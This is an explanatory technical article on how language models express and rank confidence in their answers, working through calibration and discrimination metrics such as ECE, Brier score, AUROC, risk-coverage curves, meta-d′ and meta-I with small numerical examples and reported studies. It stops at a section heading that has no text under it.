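# Relative confidence and absolute hedging in language model answers

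## What it means for a model to rank its answers by confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give wrong answers. These usually come in the same fluent prose as the right ones, so anyone who relies on the answers needs a way to decide which to check. Signs of confidence may help. A model may write "probably" or "I think", give a percentage when a user asks for one, or give the same answer all ten times it is asked a question. How sure the model sounds overall is a separate issue from whether it sounds surer when it is right than when it is wrong.

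Two imaginary assistants show how much relative confidence and absolute hedging can differ. Both give the same answers to the same three questions. Two of the answers, Canberra and 1648, are right. The third gives the wrong year for the death of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who died in 1601.

| Question | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | "I think it is probably Canberra." | "It is Canberra, without any doubt." |
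| In what year did the Peace of Westphalia end the Thirty Years' War? | "It may have been 1648, but I am not certain." | "It was 1648." |
| In what year did Tycho Brahe die? | "This is little more than a guess: perhaps 1604." | "It was almost certainly 1604." |

Someone new to the cautious assistant will probably look up all three answers, even Canberra, and may soon stop asking it questions, while someone new to the bold one will look up nothing and come away with a wrong date. Yet both assistants express the most confidence about Canberra, less about Westphalia and the least about Brahe. A reader who compared the wording of all three answers but had time to check only one would pick the Brahe date from either assistant and catch the error.

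### Level and order

The *level* of confidence is how sure a model sounds on average across its answers. The *order* of confidence, or ranking, is which of its answers a model is more sure of than others. The two assistants rank their answers in the same order but differ in level. Both properties belong to a set of answers, but people mostly read answers one at a time. Someone who sees only "almost certainly 1604" can't tell that "almost certainly" is the least confident phrase this assistant uses.

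Psychologists draw the same distinction in people's metacognition, the monitoring of their own thinking. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates a person's overall tendency to report high confidence from their ability to tell their correct judgments from their mistakes. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* treats the two as independent, so an underconfident person may still be very good at sensing which of their judgments are correct.

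That independence has a limit. Fleming and Lau imagine someone so shy that they rate every judgment as low confidence, so their ratings no longer reflect whatever they privately sense about their errors. Similarly, an assistant that put "I think" in front of every answer, and used no other hedges, would rank all its answers equally. So would one that stated everything flatly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model which hedges on every response provides no useful signal. This is right if the hedges are all alike. The cautious assistant in the table also hedges every answer, but some more strongly than others, and readers can use those differences.

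Differences in confidence level can also distort a ranking that combines answers from different sources. Sorting all six answers in the table by how sure they sound puts the bold assistant's wrong date above the cautious assistant's correct capital, although each assistant's own ranking is unchanged. A single model can have the same problem if it sounds bolder about medicine than about history.

### Four places to read confidence

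*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares four signals of confidence: the hedges in an answer, the percentage a model states, the model's internal probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Many papers call it an epistemic marker. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I am not very sure" as an example. Hedges have no built-in order, so it isn't clear whether "I believe" is stronger than "most likely". To rank answers by their hedges, researchers first have to turn the phrases into numbers, for instance by asking people to rate them or by having another language model score each phrase in context. According to the 2026 evaluation, a model's wording may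 reflect a learned style of communication rather than its certainty.

Stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence", is a number or label that the model puts in its text, such as "73%", or "high" on a scale of low, medium and high. Models usually give it because a prompt asked for it. It overlaps with hedging. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) treats "I'm 90% sure" and "I'm pretty sure" as the numerical and verbal ways to express one judgment. Unlike a verbal hedge, a percentage can be sorted directly. But both are generated text, and a model can produce "90%" for the same stylistic reasons that it produces "certainly".

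Token probability comes from a step before the text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived recipe for developers, has a model sort news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. The user of such a classifier would see only the word "Art". ("Logprobs" are the logarithms of these probabilities, the form in which developers receive them.)

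For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and use the largest as the model's confidence. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the sentence grows. Researchers commonly average over the tokens to compensate, but the result still measures how probable the wording is, and a model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "1648" and "in 1648". Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses such an average as a confidence score and describes it as a measure of fluency. To get around this problem, researchers can let the model answer, ask it in a separate query whether the answer is true, and read the probability it gives to the word "true", as Steyvers and Peters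 (2025) describe in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

Sampling agreement can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If seven runs out of ten give 1604 for Brahe's death and three give 1601, the agreement on 1604 is 70%. With the randomness switched off, the runs would nearly always give the same answer, so their agreement would mean little. Free-text answers need an extra step, because two answers may mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, one of the methods that *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reviews, groups answers by meaning. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel with one theory in psychology, which holds that people's sense of certainty comes from how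 consistently the candidate answers in their heads agree.

Users see hedges in ordinary answers and can get stated confidence by asking for it. Anyone can check sampling agreement by putting the same question to ten fresh chats, though hardly anyone is willing to; a programmer can automate this at roughly ten times the cost of a single answer. Token probabilities require technical access and the provider's cooperation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them on request. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models, that Anthropic has never provided any, and that Google provides the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Google's support seems inconsistent, since a developer in the forum thread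 *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can see its token probabilities. For most other people, availability makes little difference, because, as Cash and colleagues remark, a typical user is unlikely to know how to find or interpret these values.

The four signals can disagree, so a model may rank the same answers in four different ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to state which signal they test. They add that users, and software agents that take a model's output as input, see only the generated text. A good ranking in the token probabilities helps them only if someone builds a system that reads those probabilities.

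### Calibration and discrimination

Level and order describe the confidence alone. To judge either, someone has to mark the answers right or wrong.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on half the days of the year and 30% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the days in each half. The average forecast, 60%, matches how often it rained. But it rained less often than forecast on the 90% days and more often on the 30% days, so the forecasts are badly calibrated. They also fail to separate wet days from dry ones.

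Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every score by five points would change the model's calibration but not its discrimination.

Cacioli uses two hypothetical models to distinguish calibration from the ability to rank answers by confidence. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Model B gets only 80% right, but it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. It is miscalibrated, yet anyone who has noticed the pattern can pick out every error. Fleming and Lau give a human example, in which a quiz-taker gets 60% of the answers right and reports 90% confidence in each correct answer and 80% in each mistake. The average confidence of 86%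 is far too high, but every correct answer is rated above every mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Cacioli calls model B's confidence "far more useful", while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a measure of ranking is harder to interpret than calibration and less useful in deployment. The answer depends largely on whether the user has a record of past answers already marked right or wrong. An engineer with such a record can translate the quiz-taker's 90% into "right" and 80% into "wrong". Li and Steyvers (2025) similarly note in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration can often be repaired after the fact, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training. A person with no such record takes the 80% at face value and trusts a wrong answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of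 AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction, saying that poor calibration leads the user to misread the score, while a complete lack of discrimination means the score carries no information.

The vocabulary varies by field. Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, type 2 sensitivity or relative accuracy, and they call calibration absolute accuracy. They call the level metacognitive bias, though some use "calibration" for that too. Forecasters use the terms discrimination or resolution. Fleming and Lau list "reliability" among the names for sensitivity, but in the standard analysis of forecasts it means calibration. "Discrimination" also has a narrower meaning. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses it only for the difference between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong, which grows if the person uses more of the scale, even if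 the ranking stays the same.

### From a ranking to its use

Whether users and overseers can rely on a model's order of confidence comes down to three questions.

1. Does the model's output contain a useful order?
2. Does that order survive a change of prompt or topic?
3. Can people, or the systems that sort answers for review, act on it?

Any set of unequal scores can rank answers, even their lengths, but a confidence ranking is useful only if it puts right answers above wrong ones often enough to be worth consulting. Whether it does may depend on whether confidence is measured by hedges, stated percentages, token probabilities or agreement between sampled answers.

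A confidence ranking that holds for trivia questions under one prompt may not hold for other topics or prompts. Suppose a company adds the instruction "be concise" and the model drops many of its hedges. If every answer becomes firmer by the same amount, overall confidence rises but the ranking stays the same. If only the least confident answers lose their hedges, errors that used to rank at the bottom move up among the correct answers. A model could also rank its medical answers well and its historical answers well, yet rank them badly when the two sets are combined.

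A review system can send the least confident tenth of all answers to a human checker without anyone knowing what a given score means, as long as the errors are concentrated in that tenth. A fixed rule such as "check everything below 70%" is more fragile because it depends on the overall level of confidence staying the same. If the two assistants gave numbers that matched their manner, this rule might send the checker everything from the cautious one and nothing from the bold one. Even a perfect ranking may be of no use to a person reading a single answer, who has no other answers to compare it with and no record of the assistant's accuracy to consult. That person will probably take "almost certainly" to mean what it would mean from a colleague.

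## How calibration and discrimination are measured

One small example is enough to work through the main metrics. A model answers ten questions and gets six right, so its accuracy is 60%. Ordered from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Here are three sets of confidence scores it might have given.

| Answer | Result | High scores | Spread scores | Flat scores |
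|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 8 | right | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average | 60% right | 0.945 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

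The high scores average 34.5 points above the accuracy and the spread scores average 10 points below it, but both rank the answers in the same order. The flat scores match the accuracy exactly but do not rank the answers. Ten answers are far too few to judge a real model, but they let a reader check every figure by hand.

### Expected calibration error

Most papers measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

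$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are right, and conf_b their average confidence. Binning approximates the quantity evaluators want, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes as the average gap between a confidence value and the true chance that an answer with that value is right. Few answers in a real test share exactly the same value, so evaluators group answers with similar values.

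With ten bins of equal width, the high scores all fall in the top bin, and their ECE is 0.945 − 0.60 = 0.345. The flat scores also share a bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so their ECE is zero.

Each of the spread scores falls in its own bin, so the accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1. Any score in the middle of the scale therefore looks badly wrong, and the ECE is 0.34. The same answers and scores give an ECE of 0.22 with five bins and 0.10 with two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that ECE depends on binning choices that papers rarely justify, and that its estimates are statistically biased.

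Some benchmarks use a variant, the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them so that large ones count for more. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that this error is also zero for flat scores. It adds that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. Suppose the first five questions in the example were about medicine and the last five about history, and the model got four of the medical questions and two of the history questions right. A flat 0.60 would then be 20 points too low for medicine and 20 points too high for history, although it is perfectly calibrated for the whole set.

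### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between an answer's confidence c and its result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score combines the level and order of the confidence scores in one number, and lower is better. The spread scores get 0.173, the flat scores 0.240 and the high scores 0.344. By this measure, the flat scores, which reflect only the model's average accuracy, do better than the high scores, which rank its answers fairly well but overstate confidence in all of them.

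In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to take it apart. Put the answers into groups by confidence. Then

$$\text{Brier}\approx\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where w_k is the share of answers in group k, the barred terms with a k are that group's average confidence and accuracy, and ȳ is the overall accuracy. Reliability, despite its name, is an error: the squared version of the gap that ECE measures. Resolution is high when some groups are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so it is the same for every confidence signal on the same answers. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

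Splitting the spread scores into five pairs, from highest to lowest, gives groups with 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0 right answers. The reliability term is then 0.07, the resolution is 0.14 and the uncertainty is 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.07 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.17. The actual Brier score is 0.1725. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) explains that the two differ because scores vary inside each group. The difference is usually small, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports differences of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. For the flat scores, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

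Resolution is the part that bears on ranking, but it depends on how the answers are grouped. The high scores have a resolution of zero in five equal-width bins, because they all fall in one bin. When they are grouped in pairs by rank, their resolution is 0.14, the same as for the spread scores. With one answer per group, resolution reaches its maximum of 0.24 whatever the ranking. Resolution also doesn't measure whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If a model gave its lowest confidence to its best answers, the groups would still differ in accuracy and resolution would stay high, although the reliability term would become very bad. A comparison of two signals is therefore fair only on the same answers with comparable groups. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) made one such comparison in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*,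 and the signal with the better ECE had half the resolution of the other.

### AUROC: counting pairs

AUROC measures the ranking directly. Take every pair made of one right answer and one wrong answer. A pair earns one point if the right answer has the higher confidence, half a point if the two are tied, and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the average:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

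Here n_R and n_W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, identify this count with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to score higher than another.

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Each of the top three answers outranks all four wrong ones, which makes 12 points. Answers 5 and 6 outrank three wrong ones each, and answer 8 outranks two. The total is 20 out of 24, so AUROC is 0.83 for both the high scores and the spread scores. With the flat scores, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the average for random scores.

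AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under the curve equals the proportion of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

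ECE and AUROC can give very different results on real models. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that read images, reports that one model's stated confidence hardly moved from 0.9 and had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. On the same predictions, the model's internal signal had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. Training can also improve one metric without the other. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise, and it still used only a few high confidence values.

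With an AUROC of 0.83, a model's confidence scores still rank the wrong answer above the right one in about one in six right-wrong pairs, counting each tie as half. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the studies the paper reviews. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, this model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of them.

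### When a style of hedging is harmless

The high and spread scores have the same AUROC for a general reason. Suppose a change of style turns every confidence value c into a new value g(c), where g is strictly increasing, so g(a) is greater than g(b) whenever a is greater than b. For any right answer with confidence a and any wrong answer with confidence b, the change preserves which confidence is higher, or that they are tied. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it stays the same.

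- If a > b, then g(a) > g(b), and the pair keeps its full point.
- If a = b, then g(a) = g(b), and it keeps its half point.
- If a < b, then g(a) < g(b), and it still earns nothing.

Every pair's score stays the same, so AUROC does too. In the example, multiplying each spread score by 0.1 and adding 0.895 gives the high scores.

The proof relies on two conditions, and a style of hedging does not harm the ranking if it meets both. The style must keep distinct levels of confidence distinct, and it must shift all answers by the same rule, though not necessarily by the same number of points.

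Merging breaks the first condition. Suppose the model has only two phrases, and says "I'm sure" for the top five answers and "I think" for the rest. Four of the "I'm sure" answers are right, and so are two of the "I think" answers. AUROC falls from 0.83 to 17/24, or 0.71, because many pairs are now tied. Models also merge levels when they state numbers. Cacioli cites a finding from *Rescaling confidence* (2026) that more than 78% of responses on a scale of 0 to 100 fall on just three round values. Merging doesn't always lower AUROC, since a tie also gives half a point to a pair that was in the wrong order. But a reader can no longer tell which answers within a merged group the model was more confident in.

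An uneven shift breaks the second condition. Suppose the first two questions are medical and the model habitually adds disclaimers to medical answers, which halves its confidence in them, from 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.475 and 0.425. Both correct answers now sit below the wrong answer at 0.65. Those two pairs are now in the wrong order, so AUROC drops to 18/24, or 0.75, even though the model's medical knowledge is unchanged.

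Uneven hedging can also help. If the habit had instead halved the confidence of the wrong answer at 0.65, AUROC would have risen to 22/24, or 0.92. Disclaimers improve the ranking if they are attached mostly to wrong answers, and worsen it if they depend on the subject of the question regardless of whether the answer is right.

*Calibrated?* (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant cues by adding mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither mattered. The AUROC of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, fell by up to 3.7 points, while that of GPT-5.1 rose by as much as 3.7. Such cues can change the answers as well as the confidence, so these figures don't isolate hedging. They do show that a few words in a prompt can have effects other than shifting all scores equally.

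### The risk-coverage curve

People who use a ranking to withhold answers want to know how many errors remain among the answers they accept. *Coverage* is the share of answers accepted, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. If A is the set of accepted answers and e_i is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|A|}{N},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}e_i$$

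Accepting answers in order from most to least confident gives a curve of risk against coverage. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The table gives the curve for the example and for a second order with the same AUROC: right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong.

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
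|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, original order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Risk, second order | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The original order has an AURC of 0.19. A perfect ranking of these ten answers would get 0.11, and a random one would average 0.40, the overall error rate. The medical disclaimers from the last example raise the original AURC to 0.27. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores does not change the risk-coverage curve, which depends only on the order of the answers.

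Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on how accurate the model is. A model that is right 95% of the time gets a low AURC even if its confidence is random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, warn against comparing the accuracy of models that answer different shares of the questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. They therefore compare models at matched coverage. Where to set the threshold for answering is a separate decision that depends on how much harm an error would do.

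### What AUROC does not show

The two orders in the table have the same AUROC, 0.83, but which one is more useful depends on how many answers someone accepts. The top three answers include no errors in the original order and one in the second. The top seven include two errors in the original order and one in the second. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it gives every pair the same weight, wherever in the ranking it occurs.

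AUROC can be high even when the most confident answers are all wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Five of the wrong answers have the highest confidence, and the other 95 have the lowest. Those five rank above every right answer, but they are only 5% of the wrong answers, so AUROC is 0.95. A user who trusted only the five most confident answers would be wrong every time. A plot of the risk-coverage curve shows this at its left-hand end, but the area under the curve alone does not.

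AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Prati and Johari show that it stays the same if wrong answers become more or less common while the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers stay fixed, but new questions seldom leave those distributions fixed. Suppose a model answers 100 easy geography questions with 0.9 confidence each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 obscure chess questions with 0.1 confidence each and gets 10 right. Within each subject, every score is the same, so AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 questions, AUROC is 0.90 and ECE is zero. The scores distinguish the model's strong subject from its weak one, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. That may be enough for a user who asks about both subjects, but it doesn't help someone who asks only about geography.

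A test's range of difficulty can therefore produce a high AUROC. Comparing two models on the same questions doesn't fully solve this, because the questions may be easy for one model and hard for the other.

### Borrowing from signal detection

Psychologists have the same problem with people, and they address it with signal detection theory, which began as a way to separate an observer's ability from a habit of saying yes. They call the decision itself type 1 and the confidence judgment about it type 2, so AUROC for confidence is called *type-2 AUROC*. It is the same pair count as before.

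Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large collections of human data in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. Type-2 AUROC rose steeply as the task got easier, with an average difference of about 2.3 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. An easier task, such as judging a picture with more contrast, gives people more evidence to base their confidence on, so the rise doesn't mean that they become that much better at judging themselves.

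A measure called *meta-d′* tries to allow for this. It applies when there are two possible truths and two possible responses. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* uses a task of this kind, in which a model reads a sentence and says whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. Saying "deleted" when it was is a hit, and saying so when it was not is a false alarm. Sensitivity on the task is

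$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong responses as well as the observed ones do. Because it is in the same units as d′, psychologists can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the *M-ratio*. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, and the confidence ratings reflect only some of the evidence that went into the decision. At an M-ratio of 1, they reflect all of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer picks up more evidence after responding.

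In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each did three such tasks, with at least 10,000 trials per task, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Type-2 AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′ across models and tasks, so much of the variation in AUROC reflected how easy the task was. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging whether sentences were positive or negative had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio.

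The right measure depends on the purpose. A researcher studying how well a model monitors itself needs something like the M-ratio. A user who wants to find the errors in a batch of answers can use AUROC, because that user doesn't need to know whether good monitoring or an easy task separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

#### Is the M-ratio independent of bias?

In theory, the M-ratio should not depend on task difficulty or on a person's level of confidence (metacognitive bias), but recent tests challenge both claims. When Rahnev recoded ratings to imitate a more confident person, the M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Easier tasks lowered it by 0.18. Both shifts are small compared with the 2.3 standard deviations for AUROC. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that the M-ratio varies with task performance. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect,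 but not that the M-ratio is useless.

The same recoding raised type-2 AUROC by 0.51 standard deviations, which seems to conflict with the proof above. *The future of metacognition research* calls AUROC free of bias, which is true for a strictly increasing shift. AUROC probably rose here because people in these experiments had only a few ratings to choose from. On a four-point scale, someone who tries to raise every rating by one can't raise the fours, so threes and fours merge and the shift no longer meets the first of the two conditions.

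Rahnev also found that a person's M-ratio varies considerably from day to day. With 400 trials per day, its test-retest reliability was 0.42, and values below 0.5 are considered poor. This matters less for language models, since a program can run them through tens of thousands of trials.

A more basic limit is that most questions people ask a chatbot don't have two fixed responses. "In what year did Tycho Brahe die?" has one right answer and many wrong ones, so it has no false-alarm rate, d′ or meta-d′. Researchers can still calculate these measures by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two possible truths. But Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, stays near 1 whatever the model does. The M-ratio is also undefined when d′ is zero.

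#### Meta-I: confidence as information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs no d′. *Meta-I* is the number of bits of information that confidence gives about whether an answer is right:

$$\text{meta-}I=H(r)-\sum_c P(c)\,H(r\mid c)$$

H(r), the entropy of correctness, measures how uncertain someone who knows only the accuracy would be about whether an answer is right. It is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the confidence in each answer.

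At 60% accuracy, H(r) is 0.971 bits. Suppose the model says "I'm sure" for the top five answers, of which 80% are right, and "I think" for the others, of which 40% are right. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.846 bits, so meta-I is 0.125 bits, about 13% of H(r). Cacioli uses this percentage to measure efficiency. Dayan also offers a version that divides by what an ideal observer with the same d′ would achieve, but that version again requires a d′.

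Meta-I gives credit for finer distinctions, which Dayan faults the M-ratio for not doing. A rater who can tell 80–85% cases from 85–90% cases should score higher than one who lumps them together. However, small samples inflate meta-I. If the ten answers are split into five groups of two, confidence seems to resolve 59% of the uncertainty. With ten groups of one, it seems to resolve all of it, even if the scores are random. Researchers correct for this by shuffling the scores many times and subtracting the information that appears by chance.

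Like Murphy's resolution, meta-I does not depend on whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* presents the measure's few assumptions about the confidence scale as an advantage. But a model that is surest when wrong could have a high meta-I, so anyone who sorts answers by confidence has reason to check AUROC as well. If every answer is right, there is no uncertainty to resolve, so the percentage resolved is undefined. AUROC is also undefined, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

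### Cacioli's study of metacognitive efficiency

Cacioli applied meta-I to four small models with downloadable weights, each with seven to nine billion parameters. They answered 5,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, at seven settings of temperature, the control for how random a model's word choice is. That makes 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, divided into eight levels. These are the results at a temperature of 1.0, with accuracy and AUROC for TriviaQA:

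| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | Uncertainty resolved, TriviaQA | Uncertainty resolved, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 26.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 15.1% | 10.8% |

On trivia questions, confidence carried about twice as much information about correctness in the best model as in the worst. Accuracy was a poor guide to how informative a model's confidence was. The rank correlation between the two was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions, and with only four models even −0.80 could easily be due to chance. Meta-I and AUROC ranked the models in the same order on both collections, so AUROC, the simpler measure, would have led to the same conclusions here.

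When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's trivia answers, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3-Base, 24 for Llama-3-Instruct and 17 for Gemma-2. The gain followed meta-I perfectly across the four models, but this is less impressive because both figures come from the same answers and scores. Llama-3-Base had the most informative confidence, yet its accepted answers were only 74.0% accurate, compared with 80.1% for Gemma-2 and 82.8% for Llama-3-Instruct, so a buyer has to consider both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks its answers.

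Each model's ranking was also uneven across subjects, and was weakest in science and technology for all four. Gemma-2's confidence resolved 27.5% of the uncertainty about popular culture but only 7.9% about science, a difference that its overall AUROC of 0.760 does not show. Temperature mattered less. Between 0.3 and 1.0, the figure hardly changed for three of the models, though their accuracy fell. It rose markedly for Llama-3-Base, perhaps because the extra errors were improbable strings of words that were easy to spot. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), an earlier study by the same researcher, found that AUROC rose with temperature for all three models tested, but it used an automatic marking program that later proved faulty.

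Cacioli also looked at the shape of the ROC curve, which gives some indication of how often wrong answers receive high confidence. In Llama-3-Base, confidence varied more among wrong answers than among right ones, while in Mistral it varied more among right ones. For a given AUROC, a wider spread among wrong answers puts more of them at both extremes, including the high-confidence end, where a user is least likely to check them.

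The faulty marking also affected the first versions of the efficiency study. The program often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, which penalised wordy models most. Those versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Correcting the marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points, lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792, and moved it from first place to third in meta-I. In July 2026, Cacioli withdrew the claim about less accurate models, along with the M-ratios used in the first version. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey from the same month, still repeats the M-ratio ranking.

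Every metric in this section depends on the answers being marked correctly. Even the corrected marking program makes errors: 18.4% of the answers it still rejects are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4. A gap of a few hundredths between two models' AUROCs, like the one between the two Llama models here, may therefore be due as much to the marking as to the models' confidence.

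## What sets the level of hedging, and what correcting it changes

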